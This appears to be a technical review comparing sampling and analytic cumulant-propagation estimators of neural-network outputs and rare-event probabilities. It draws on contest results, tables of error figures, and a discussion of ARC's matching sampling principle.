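Both importance samplers use gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes those tokens more likely at each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so the token it picks at one position can depend on the tokens at the others.

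The extrapolation methods run the model on ordinary inputs and use its internal values to estimate how often it would output the target. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often that gap would close. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) whitens the activations just before the logits and splits each one into two parts, a component along a direction that makes the target more likely and a remainder. Combining every component with every remainder turns $n$ activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, so 65,536 runs provide about 4.3 billion combinations.

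Importance sampling did best, followed by QLD. GLD was barely better than the best constant guess. The importance samplers had the advantage of running the model on inputs that produce the target, whereas the other two methods relied on assumptions about a part of the distribution they had never observed. QLD assumes that the component and the remainder are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated, which leaves a bias that more samples cannot remove.

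ITGIS tended to do better on the smallest model and MHIS on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens, which ITGIS can't account for.

The extrapolation methods came out of ARC's research programme. In answer to the forum question *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper*, a former ARC researcher called the outcome a negative, though not conclusive, result for that programme.

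### Later work on language models

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with two changes and got a different ranking. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, because their measure of error is infinite when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu instead scored the raw estimates, using a measure that stays finite at zero. They also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

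They added their own splitting method, GA-AMLS, which avoids the problem with text by moving activations instead of tokens. The table gives the average error on a scale that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

The importance samplers now rank last because they often find no input that produces a very rare target, and so return an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's adjustment had hidden much of this failure.

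The order of the other two methods, GA-AMLS and QLD, is less certain. QLD tends to overestimate, so it scores better when the scoring penalises underestimates more heavily. The reference values are also noisy, since an output with a probability of $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in $2^{32}$ runs. When Parulekar and Liu left out the noisiest targets, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently on the scale used in the table. The methods were also not compared at equal compute, since GA-AMLS uses 800 to 1,000 times as many FLOPs per target as QLD.

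GA-AMLS also depends on an assumption about the tails, because it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations. Parulekar and Liu tried several fits on 12 targets, using the hardest of the eight input distributions. With a normal distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 8% for the heavier-tailed distribution they used in the main experiments.

Importance sampling has done better on a related problem, where the prompt is fixed and the model's reply is random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given request. Its proposal distribution is an unsafe version of the same model, made by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling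 to produce matching estimates.

The weights could easily become very large, because each token in the reply multiplies the weight by its own ratio. A comment on the forum post *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts* gives an example in which each token's ratio is capped at 2. Over 100 tokens, the product can still reach $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Angell and colleagues limit the problem by using the unsafe model to generate only the start of the reply. The original model generates the rest, where every ratio is exactly 1. They also mix the original model's probabilities into the proposal.

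The evidence is strongest for probabilities of about $10^{-4}$ and above. The brute-force reference used 10,000 samples per request, and the comparison left out requests with no harmful reply in those samples. The method also produces much smaller estimates, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, which are too small to check with 10,000 samples.

The forum post describes an extrapolation method. It measures the failure rate in altered versions of the model that fail often, then extends the trend to the original model. The trend is empirical and, according to the post, may not hold in other settings.

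### A rare-event test on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events in random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers. They replaced the last ReLU with a threshold function, which outputs 1 if the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. Their estimator tracked cumulants up to order 3 and used about as many FLOPs as 5,695 forward passes.

With 5,695 plain samples, $1/N$ is about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. At probabilities 100 times lower, cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30%, whereas the formula for plain Monte Carlo gives about 1,000%. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every baseline until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than $1/N$. At still lower probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero.

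For probabilities below $1/N$, the methods ranked as follows, from best to worst:

1. Cumulant propagation.
2. Sampling the mean, variance and third cumulant of each final pre-activation, then calculating the probability from them analytically.
3. Sampling only the mean and variance, and assuming a normal distribution. This is similar to GLD.
4. Guessing zero.
5. Plain Monte Carlo.

The second and third baselines are hybrids, so cumulant propagation was compared with more than plain sampling. The gap between these two shows that the third cumulant matters, since it measures how lopsided the distribution is and so affects the size of its upper tail. Replacing the sampled mean and variance with values from cumulant propagation made little difference to the normal approximation, because its error came mostly from the missing higher cumulants.

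Wu and colleagues didn't test importance sampling or splitting, the two methods designed for rare events, and they tried quasi-Monte Carlo only on ordinary means. They also didn't combine the two hybrids with whitening or any other variance reduction. The second baseline did worse than cumulant propagation because its sampled cumulants were less accurate. Better-chosen inputs might narrow that gap, though they would do little for a direct count of rare events.

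A rough calculation suggests that splitting could have been competitive for a single neuron. If 5,695 passes were divided among levels that each keep a tenth of the inputs, and the copies were independent, the relative error would be about 23% at a probability of $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$. The error would be larger in practice. Cumulant propagation estimates the probabilities for all 256 neurons in one calculation. Splitting and importance sampling usually target one event at a time, so they would have to divide the same budget among the neurons.

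## Which approach wins as width, depth and budget change

For ordinary means, the ranking depends mainly on the network's depth relative to its width. In shallow or very wide networks, cumulant propagation beats sampling, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. At width 256 and 32 layers, covariance propagation roughly ties with plain Monte Carlo when each has the compute of about 500 forward passes, but sampling wins easily when each has the compute of 65,000.

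### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues proved two theorems bounding the compute cumulant propagation needs to reach an MSE of order $\varepsilon^2$. For a network of width $n$, plain Monte Carlo needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples at about $n^2$ operations each, or $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ in total. The basic version of cumulant propagation has the same bound, up to a constant factor. A factorised version, which stores the highest cumulants as products of smaller arrays, needs only $n/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, so its advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width.

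Tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives an MSE of order $1/n^K$, and for $K \ge 3$ the factorised version takes about $n^K$ operations. Sampling needs about $n^K$ samples, or $n^{K+2}$ operations, for the same MSE, so the advantage at exactly this target is $n^2$. A slightly stricter target requires cumulants up to order $K+1$, which take about $n^{K+1}$ operations, so the advantage falls to the factor $n$ in the theorem, which covers this worst case.

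The theorems assume independent normal weights and polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe that the proofs extend to it. They also hold the depth fixed while the width grows, so the constants can depend on depth in any way. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the variance-normalised MSE is at most

$$c_K\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $c_K$ depends only on the order. At width 256, their measured errors grew roughly as $L^K$ in the deeper networks. The normalised error of plain Monte Carlo doesn't grow with depth.

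These rates depend on computing each neuron's variance exactly. When Wu and colleagues used the truncated formula for the variances too, and dropped an extra term that they track at odd orders, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

### Margins at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation at orders 1 to 4 on five random networks of each size. With four hidden layers, it beat plain Monte Carlo at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Better sampling could close only part of that gap. The table compares cumulant propagation's gains with the gain from removing all of a sampler's error at Hermite degrees 1 and 2, which is about what good quasi-Monte Carlo points achieve at 8 layers.

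| Hidden layers | Analytic gain over plain Monte Carlo | Gain from removing degrees 1 and 2 | Analytic margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 | 7.6 | about 130 |
| 4 | 10–100 | 3.4 | about 3–30 |
| 8, covariance propagation | about 13 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| 8, order 4 | below 1 | 2.1 | none |

The figure of 13 comes from the contest's 8-layer networks, and the other analytic gains come from Wu and colleagues. Results with GELU and tanh activations were similar to those with ReLU. The method did poorly in narrow networks, where raising the order could make it worse.

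Third-order propagation is still worthwhile at 8 layers. In *Monetizing the approach to the moment-propagation frontier*, hyojun_kwon reports how much it lowered the MSE of covariance propagation at width 256:

| Hidden layers | MSE reduction from adding third cumulants |
|---|---|
| 4 | 46 times |
| 8 | 55 times |
| 16 | 8 times |
| 32 | 1.3 times |

According to 504aldo's *Everything we tried*, a write-up of an entry in the contest's second phase, the factorised third-order version takes about $30n^3L^2$ FLOPs. A forward pass takes $2n^2L$, so this equals $15nL$ passes, or about 31,000 at 8 layers. A 55-fold reduction from covariance propagation's MSE of $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ gives about $6.7 \times 10^{-7}$. Plain Monte Carlo with 31,000 samples has an MSE of about $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$, nearly nine times as high, and a sampler with a gain of 2.2 would have an MSE four times as high.

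### Where the two methods cross

keenanpepper (2026), in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, asked whether analytic estimators lose at 32 layers because of the width, the depth or the ratio between them. jamesrahenry answered with a grid of 35 network shapes. The test compared covariance propagation, with no fitted corrections, against plain Monte Carlo at equal compute. Covariance propagation needs two matrix products per layer, or $4n^3L$ FLOPs in all, which pays for $2n$ samples. Each figure is the MSE of covariance propagation divided by that of plain Monte Carlo, so the analytic method wins below 1.

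| Hidden layers | Width 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

The ratios use median errors because a few difficult networks dominate the averages. At width 256 and 32 layers, the ratio's 95% interval is 0.75 to 1.38, so the result is a tie. Noise in individual entries probably explains why width 512 looks worse than width 256 at 48 layers.

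Wu and colleagues' conjecture predicts this pattern. With $2n$ samples, plain Monte Carlo has a normalised MSE of $1/(2n)$. If covariance propagation has $c_2(L/n)^2$, the ratio is

$$2n \times c_2\frac{L^2}{n^2} = 2c_2\,\frac{L^2}{n}.$$

For 8 to 24 layers and widths of at least 256, $0.4\,L^2/n$ matches every entry in the grid to within about 25%. The depth at which the methods tie should therefore grow only as the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width should roughly double it. In deeper networks the formula is too pessimistic about covariance propagation, whose error at width 256 levelled off at about $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$ from 24 layers on.

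jamesrahenry concludes that width dominates. Doubling the depth matters more, though. At width 256, going from 8 to 16 layers raises the ratio by a factor of 3.4, while doubling the width at 16 layers lowers it by a factor of only 1.8.

The FLOP count in the grid slightly favours sampling. A covariance matrix is symmetric, and code that uses this symmetry takes about $3n^3$ FLOPs per layer instead of $4n^3$, which would lower every ratio by a quarter. Fitted corrections lower the ratios further, typically by a factor of 5 to 10 according to jamesrahenry.

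### Phase 1: a tie at 500 passes, a defeat at 65,000

The grid shows a tie at width 256 and 32 layers, but in WhestBench's first phase, which used the same shape, variations of sampling tended to do best, according to AIcrowd. The difference is the compute budget, which allows plain Monte Carlo 512 samples in the grid and allowed about 65,000 in the contest.

| Compute, in forward passes | Plain Monte Carlo | Sampler with half the variance | Covariance propagation |
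|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | $7.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 6,500 | $6.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 65,000 | $6.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Covariance propagation does not improve with the extra compute. The next order would take about 123,000 passes here ($15nL$), nearly twice the budget. Fourth-order propagation needed 122 GB of memory at this depth in hyojun_kwon's implementation.

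Phase 1 opened on 18 June 2026, and its public leaderboard had stopped changing by 18 August. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the entries on private networks when it launched Phase 2, so these are public scores, not final results.

| Estimator | MSE | Share of budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | $8.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | under 1% | $84 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| keenanpepper, learned analytic estimator | $1.50 \times 10^{-5}$ | 13% | $19.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
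| Team Puffi, analytic entry | $2.66 \times 10^{-6}$ | 62% | $16.5 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Plain Monte Carlo | $6.47 \times 10^{-7}$ | 100% | $6.47 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| skye_nygaard, Kerdock directions | $2.42 \times 10^{-7}$ | 64% | $1.55 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| skibidi toilet, Kerdock directions | $2.05 \times 10^{-7}$ | 42% | $0.86 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| ednacob, unpublished method | $3.63 \times 10^{-8}$ | 51% | $0.18 \times 10^{-7}$ |

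None of the three analytic estimators reached plain Monte Carlo's score. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* also began with an analytic estimator, and its whitened antithetic sampler scored 23 times better.

keenanpepper's estimator was trained on about 500,000 random networks. It carries the means, the second moments and a compressed form of the third cumulants, and learns its corrections from the final error after all 32 layers. The MSE was 4.8 times lower than that of the analytic calculation it was built on. After submitting it, keenanpepper found that the main learned component had almost no effect on the predictions and used 61% of the compute. Removing it would have improved the score to $15.0 \times 10^{-7}$.

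Team Puffi's analytic entry came closer to the accuracy of sampling. It tracks third cumulants and rebuilds an approximate fourth cumulant at each layer from at most four patterns. jamesrahenry reports that, on 30 new networks, the entry's MSE was 77% lower than that of third-order propagation and 48% lower than that of fourth-order propagation, and that it used about 1/200 of the compute of fourth-order propagation. Its MSE was still 7.9 times that of a Kerdock sampler on the same networks.

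Those results imply an MSE of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ for third-order propagation, about five times lower than Henry's figure for covariance propagation and a much larger improvement than hyojun_kwon's factor of 1.3. The implementations and test networks differ, so it isn't clear which improvement is more typical. Neither improvement would bring third-order propagation close to the samplers.

### Why the error builds up over 32 layers

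When the Alignment Research Center announced the contest, it said that its methods "break down as the depth grows". The error at any one layer is small. When Henry gave the calculation for the last layer the true mean and covariance of its inputs, the MSE was $1.16 \times 10^{-6}$. Covariance propagation through all 32 layers gave an MSE of $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$, 52 times larger, so nearly all of the final error comes from earlier layers.

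Later layers don't shrink an error made at an earlier one. Activations scale with their inputs, so means and standard deviations that are all 1% too high at one layer are still 1% too high at the output. hyojun_kwon measured how strongly an error in the means carries over from one layer to the next and found a factor slightly above 1. Each layer also adds its own error.

The obvious remedy is to correct the calculation at every layer, but correcting only part of it can make the answer worse. Henry replaced different parts of the calculated state with their true values after each layer:

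| Replaced with true values at every layer | Final MSE |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Means | $1.64 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Variances | $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Full covariance matrix | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Correcting the variances tripled the error because the errors in the means and variances partly cancel. For example, suppose a pre-activation has a true mean of 0 and a true standard deviation of 1, which gives a mean activation of 0.399 after the ReLU. If the calculation estimates a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 1.06, the ReLU formula gives 0.398. Correcting only the standard deviation lowers the result to 0.374.

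More accurate formulas can fail for the same reason. Henry used the true skewness and kurtosis of each pre-activation to correct the ReLU formula. In a single layer, with true inputs, this cut the squared bias of the mean from $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$. But using the correction throughout the 32-layer calculation raised the final MSE from $6.3 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8.8 \times 10^{-5}$. hyojun_kwon trained a replacement for the layer calculation that was 40% more accurate over one step, but its error grew by 12,000% when it ran through the whole network.

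Henry's solution was to fit the corrections one layer at a time, fitting each to the states that the corrected earlier layers produce, including their remaining errors. With 512 coefficients fitted on 40 networks, this lowered the MSE on 56 networks not used for fitting from $7.55 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8.1 \times 10^{-6}$. The resulting estimator is Henry's hybrid with 4,096 samples, which is still slightly worse than plain Monte Carlo at equal compute.

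### What perfect moments would achieve

Experiments that supply the true moments also show how accurate an analytic method could become if it solved the accumulation problem. Four of them closely agree on how much accuracy the true means and covariances provide. The last column gives the number of plain Monte Carlo samples needed to reach the same MSE.

| True values supplied | Measured by | MSE | Equivalent samples |
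|---|---|---|---|
| Means, at every layer | Henry | $1.64 \times 10^{-6}$ | 25,000 |
| Means and covariances, before the last layer | Henry | $1.16 \times 10^{-6}$ | 35,000 |
| Means and standard deviations of the final pre-activations | amalgonim | $8.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 46,000 |
| Means and covariances, at every layer | keenanpepper | $8.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | 50,000 |

A covariance calculation takes about as much compute as 500 forward passes. With perfect moments, it would be as accurate as plain Monte Carlo with 50,000 passes, so at small budgets it could reduce the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of about 100. At the full Phase 1 budget, plain Monte Carlo would still be slightly more accurate than the covariance calculation, and the Kerdock samplers would be about four times as accurate. In the contest, keenanpepper's figure would score about $0.81 \times 10^{-7}$, close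 to the $0.86 \times 10^{-7}$ of the best documented sampler.

trim_qewas (2026), in *The Compendium*, collected many experiments of this kind. According to jamesrahenry, supplying the true means and covariances gave a score of $0.55 \times 10^{-7}$. This estimator also averages in some samples, which probably explains why its score is lower than keenanpepper's. An analytic estimate with an MSE of $8.1 \times 10^{-7}$, averaged with trim_qewas's sampling part at $1.92 \times 10^{-6}$, should have an MSE of $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$ and score $0.57 \times 10^{-7}$.

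Adding the true skewness and kurtosis of every neuron improved the score to $0.082 \times 10^{-7}$. The leading entry's score was still 5.4 times better, so trim_qewas concluded that no method based on moments could reach the top of the leaderboard. AIcrowd has since removed the leading entry. The final leader, ednacob, has a score of $0.18 \times 10^{-7}$, and a calculation with perfect moments up to order 4 would beat it by a factor of more than 2. So the limit applies to methods that assume normality, and higher moments could in principle overcome it.

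### Phase 2: third cumulants win at width 1,024

Phase 2 made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, which cut $L^2/n$ from 4 to 0.25 and reversed the ranking. By 10 September 2026, 504aldo had an analytic entry with an MSE of $2.13 \times 10^{-8}$, using a quarter of the budget. Its score of $5.4 \times 10^{-9}$ was about 220 times lower than plain Monte Carlo's score of about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$, but it ranked only tenth of 139. The leader, marius_binner, had an MSE of $1.71 \times 10^{-8}$ with 16% of the budget. Submissions closed on 17 October, so the final order may be different.

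504aldo's entry started from Wu and colleagues' third-order method, which would have taken 3.7 times the budget. The third cumulants of 1,024 neurons form an array of about a billion numbers, so the program stores them as a sum of contributions, one from each earlier ReLU layer. It carries each contribution forward through the weights as a few smaller matrices. The ReLU calculation at the next layer needs only the skewness of each neuron and the cumulants in which one neuron appears twice and another once. Computing only those parts of the array brought the method within budget without changing its answer.

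| Version | MSE | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance propagation | $3.93 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2.4% |
| Third cumulants | $4.46 \times 10^{-8}$ | 49.9% |
| With approximate fourth cumulants | $2.26 \times 10^{-8}$ | 49.2% |
| With further corrections and a cheaper last layer | $2.08 \times 10^{-8}$ | 47.8% |
| With compressed contributions from early layers | $2.13 \times 10^{-8}$ | 36.7% |
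| With faster matrix multiplication | $2.13 \times 10^{-8}$ | 25.3% |

Using third cumulants lowered the MSE by a factor of 88 for 21 times the compute, whereas sampling would have lowered it by only a factor of 21. Adding fourth cumulants then halved the error with almost no extra compute. 504aldo found that the part needed here was nearly proportional to the covariance matrix away from its diagonal, so one fitted number per layer was enough to rebuild it. Another contestant tested a different part of the fourth cumulant and found no such relationship in the deeper layers, so the shortcut doesn't apply to the fourth cumulant as a whole.

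Better sampling recovers little of this margin. The whitened antithetic sampler in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* had an MSE of $1.074 \times 10^{-5}$ with 4,038 passes. A quarter of the budget, or more exactly 25.3%, would allow about 16,600 passes. If the error falls as $1/N$, the sampler's MSE would be

$$1.074 \times 10^{-5} \times \frac{4{,}038}{16{,}600} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-6},$$

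which is about 120 times that of 504aldo's entry. A sampler can use faster matrix multiplication too, so it is fairer to compare both methods without it. The analytic entry then takes 36.7% of the budget, and the margin is about 85. Whitening might also work somewhat better with more samples, but it would have to become dozens of times more effective to close the gap. With ordinary matrix multiplication, matching the analytic MSE would take about 2 million whitened passes, or 31 times the whole budget.

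Adding samples to the analytic estimate would barely help either. Spending the remaining three quarters of the budget on whitened samples and averaging them in with the best weight would quadruple the total compute but lower the MSE by only about 2%.

The reversal between the phases is about as large as Wu and colleagues' conjecture predicts. The ratio $L/n$ fell by a factor of 8, so the normalised MSE should fall by a factor of $8^3 = 512$ for third-order propagation. The figure inferred from Team Puffi's test and 504aldo's result together imply a factor of about 520. For covariance propagation, the predicted factor is 64 and the measured factor is about 40.

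The same scaling gives a rule for third-order propagation. Its factorised version costs $15nL$ forward passes, so its MSE relative to plain Monte Carlo with equal compute is

$$15nL \times c_3\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^3 = 15c_3\left(\frac{L^2}{n}\right)^2 \approx 2.2\left(\frac{L^2}{n}\right)^2,$$

where 504aldo's third-order result sets the constant. At width 256, this predicts gains of about 1,900 with 2 hidden layers, 120 with 4 and 7 with 8, in reasonable agreement with the measurements. At 32 layers it predicts that plain Monte Carlo is 35 times better. The two methods should tie at about 13 layers for width 256 and 26 layers for width 1,024.

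For the Phase 2 networks, the rule gives third-order propagation a gain of only about 7. 504aldo's entry did much better because it reduced the compute by a factor of 15 and then halved the error with fourth cumulants. A better implementation can therefore move the crossover to deeper networks.

Larger budgets eventually favour sampling unless the analytic method can keep improving. Plain Monte Carlo's error goes to zero at any width as samples are added, whereas cumulant propagation improves only by going to higher order, which may stop helping. Wu and colleagues list as open problems whether higher orders keep helping at fixed width and whether any analytic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit.

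### The better method in each regime

The margins below compare MSE at equal compute unless stated otherwise. "Better sampling" means removing degrees 1 and 2 in the first two rows, quasi-Monte Carlo at 8 layers, and whitened antithetic pairs in Phase 2.

| Width × hidden layers | Compute, in forward passes | Better method | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 2 | wide range | cumulant propagation | about 1,000 over plain Monte Carlo, 130 over better sampling |
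| 256 × 4 | wide range | cumulant propagation | 10–100 over plain Monte Carlo, 3–30 over better sampling |
| 256 × 8 | about 400 | covariance propagation | 13 over plain Monte Carlo, 6 over better sampling |
| 256 × 8 | about 31,000 | third-order propagation | about 9 over plain Monte Carlo, 4 over better sampling (estimated) |
| 256 × 8 | enough for order 4 | sampling | plain Monte Carlo beats fourth-order propagation |
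| 256 × 32 | about 500 | neither | plain Monte Carlo and uncorrected covariance propagation tie |
| 256 × 32 | about 65,000 | sampling | Kerdock sampler about 8 times better than the best documented analytic entry (compute not exactly equal) |
| 1,024 × 16 | about 1,500 | covariance propagation | about 13 over plain Monte Carlo |
| 1,024 × 16 | about 16,600 | third-order propagation with approximate fourth cumulants | about 220 over plain Monte Carlo, 85–120 over better sampling |

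## Whether better samplers undermine the case for analytic estimators

ARC bases its case for analytic estimators on a conjecture that a good enough one always exists, not on how they rank today, when samplers do better on deep networks of modest width. But the conjecture only requires matching plain Monte Carlo, and several samplers are much better than that.

### The matching sampling principle

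In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. It concerns a program $M_\theta(c, x)$ with parameters $\theta$, such as a network's weights. Besides the random input $x$, the program takes a context $c$, and the task is to estimate the average output over $x$ for a randomly chosen $c$. The principle has three nested parts:

- For every architecture $M$, there is an estimator $G_M$ such that
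- for all parameters $\theta$, there is an explanation $\pi$, at most a constant times as long as $\theta$, such that
- for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, the estimate $G_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon)$ meets three conditions.

The conditions are:

1. It takes at most a constant times as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of $M_\theta$.
2. Averaged over contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of plain Monte Carlo with $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples:
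$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\big(G_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
3. It is mechanistic.

The estimator is fixed first and has to work for every network with the same architecture. The explanation is chosen after the network but before the context and the tolerance, so it can depend only on the network. It is meant to describe structure that the estimator would not have time to find, such as that only ten of a hundred inputs affect the output. It is written for a program, so it may be as incomprehensible to people as the weights.

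The context prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer, because with a 100-bit context there are about $10^{30}$ answers, far too many to list.

For random networks, the weights are the context and $\theta$ is empty, so there is no explanation. For trained networks, ARC has a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. ARC would consider it well worth doubling the cost of training to avoid a catastrophe.

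Plain Monte Carlo already meets the first two conditions, and *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that the third is there to exclude it. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but loosely it means deducing the average from the program's structure, without assuming that unseen cases resemble the seen ones.

In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, ARC gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any calculation, the best guess is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. The first digit is 5. A mechanistic estimator replaces only that digit's expected value of 4.5 with 5 and gets 90.5, whereas a sampler that had drawn only this digit would estimate $20 \times 5 = 100$.

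A mechanistic estimator may check individual cases, and sometimes it has to. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends on only ten of them, which leaves 1,024 distinct cases. Suppose the outputs on these cases are as patternless as coin tosses. An estimator that checks $m$ cases and counts the others as one half has an MSE of $(1{,}024 - m)/(4 \times 1{,}024^2)$, while plain Monte Carlo with $m$ samples has an MSE of $1/(4m)$. The mechanistic estimator's advantage is smallest at $m = 512$, where its MSE is a quarter of Monte Carlo's. This is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general, and expects large gains only where there is structure to exploit.

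### Turning a clever sampler into a new program

A sampler that also uses the fact that only ten bits matter can avoid checking the same case twice, which narrows the gap in this example from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2 at $m = 512$. On the contest's 32-layer networks, the Kerdock directions are about 2.3 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, so an analytic estimator could satisfy the principle there and still perform worse than a sampler.

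ARC's reply is that clever samplers do better because they exploit structure, and that a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. It also offers an argument that the principle, if true, nearly implies this:

1. Take any unbiased sampler $S(\theta, r)$, which uses random bits $r$ to estimate the average output of $M_\theta$.
2. Treat the whole sampler as a new program, $M'_\theta(r) = S(\theta, r)$, with $r$ as its random input.
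3. Because $S$ is unbiased, $M'_\theta$ has the same average output as $M_\theta$.
4. The variance of $M'_\theta$ is the sampler's MSE.
5. Apply the principle to $M'$ with $\varepsilon = 1$. There must be a mechanistic estimator whose squared error is at most the sampler's MSE and which takes about as long as one run of the sampler.

With antithetic pairs, for example, $r$ is a normal input and the new program contains two copies of the network. With the complete Kerdock set, $r$ is a random rotation and the program contains 66,048 copies. The principle then implies that some mechanistic estimator reaches an MSE of about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ using roughly as much compute as 66,048 forward passes.

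The sampler can be biased. If its bias is $b$, the mechanistic estimator targets an average that is off by $b$ and has an MSE of at most $2(b^2 + \mathrm{Var}(M'_\theta))$, which is twice the sampler's MSE. The argument therefore covers hybrids, including those with approximate centres.

Wu and colleagues conjecture more broadly that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to the training history or whatever other process selected the parameters. Their intuition is that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. They call the conjecture bold because it would let one estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

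### What the reduction doesn't settle

The reduction is only as convincing as the principle is for programs like $M'$. This adds no formal assumption, because the principle already covers every architecture, but the evidence for the principle is much narrower. Wu and colleagues' theorems require independent weights, while the copies of the network inside $M'$ share their weights. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs because they also reuse their weights.

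The new program also needs its own explanation. An explanation of the original network may not be enough, because the estimator now has to be more accurate in the same time. It may have to take account of why the sampler's errors cancel, for example that the Kerdock directions are exact up to degree 5. This holds for every network, so it could be built into the estimator, but nobody has shown how an estimator would use it.

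A more practical weakness is that the first condition allows the estimator to take any constant multiple of the sampling time, and the constant can differ between architectures. If it were 3 for the Kerdock program, the estimator could take three times as long as the sampler, which would more than cancel the Kerdock set's 2.3-fold advantage over plain Monte Carlo. The principle describes how running time grows as the tolerance shrinks, so it can't be used to settle comparisons as close as those at 32 layers.

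The argument also has a gap. For antithetic pairs, one estimator covers every sample size, because drawing more pairs just means a smaller $\varepsilon$. But a lattice or a whitened sample of a different size is a different program, so the principle could supply a different estimator, with a different constant, for each size. ARC acknowledges that the argument isn't perfectly tight for this kind of reason.

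Finally, the reduction implies that an estimator exists but doesn't produce an algorithm, so a sampler's win in the contest doesn't refute it. But that also makes the principle hard to test, and someone who doubts the principle for ordinary networks has no reason to accept it for more complicated programs.

Small trained networks, such as those in ARC's *AlgZoo*, are a better test because they have structure to exploit. One of these networks has 10 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers. ARC estimated its error rate, about 1 in 13,000, with a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. For a network with 32 parameters and three numbers, ARC's analysis roughly matched sampling. ARC hasn't matched sampling for a network with 432 parameters and ten numbers, and says doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

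### Error bars and events that no sample shows

Unlike a purely analytic estimate, a sampled correction provides a measure of its own error. Suppose the control variate $h$ is a rough approximation to the network $f$, with an exactly known mean $a$ and a coefficient of 1. The estimate is unbiased however poor $h$ is, and the scatter of the differences $f - h$ gives an error bar. A bad approximation widens the error bar but doesn't make it wrong. Covariance propagation is analytic and has no such error bar, and contestants discovered its upward bias by comparing it with sampled values.

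The protection is weaker in hybrids with an approximate centre, such as Team Puffi's, because an error in the centre shifts every correction equally and so doesn't change their scatter.

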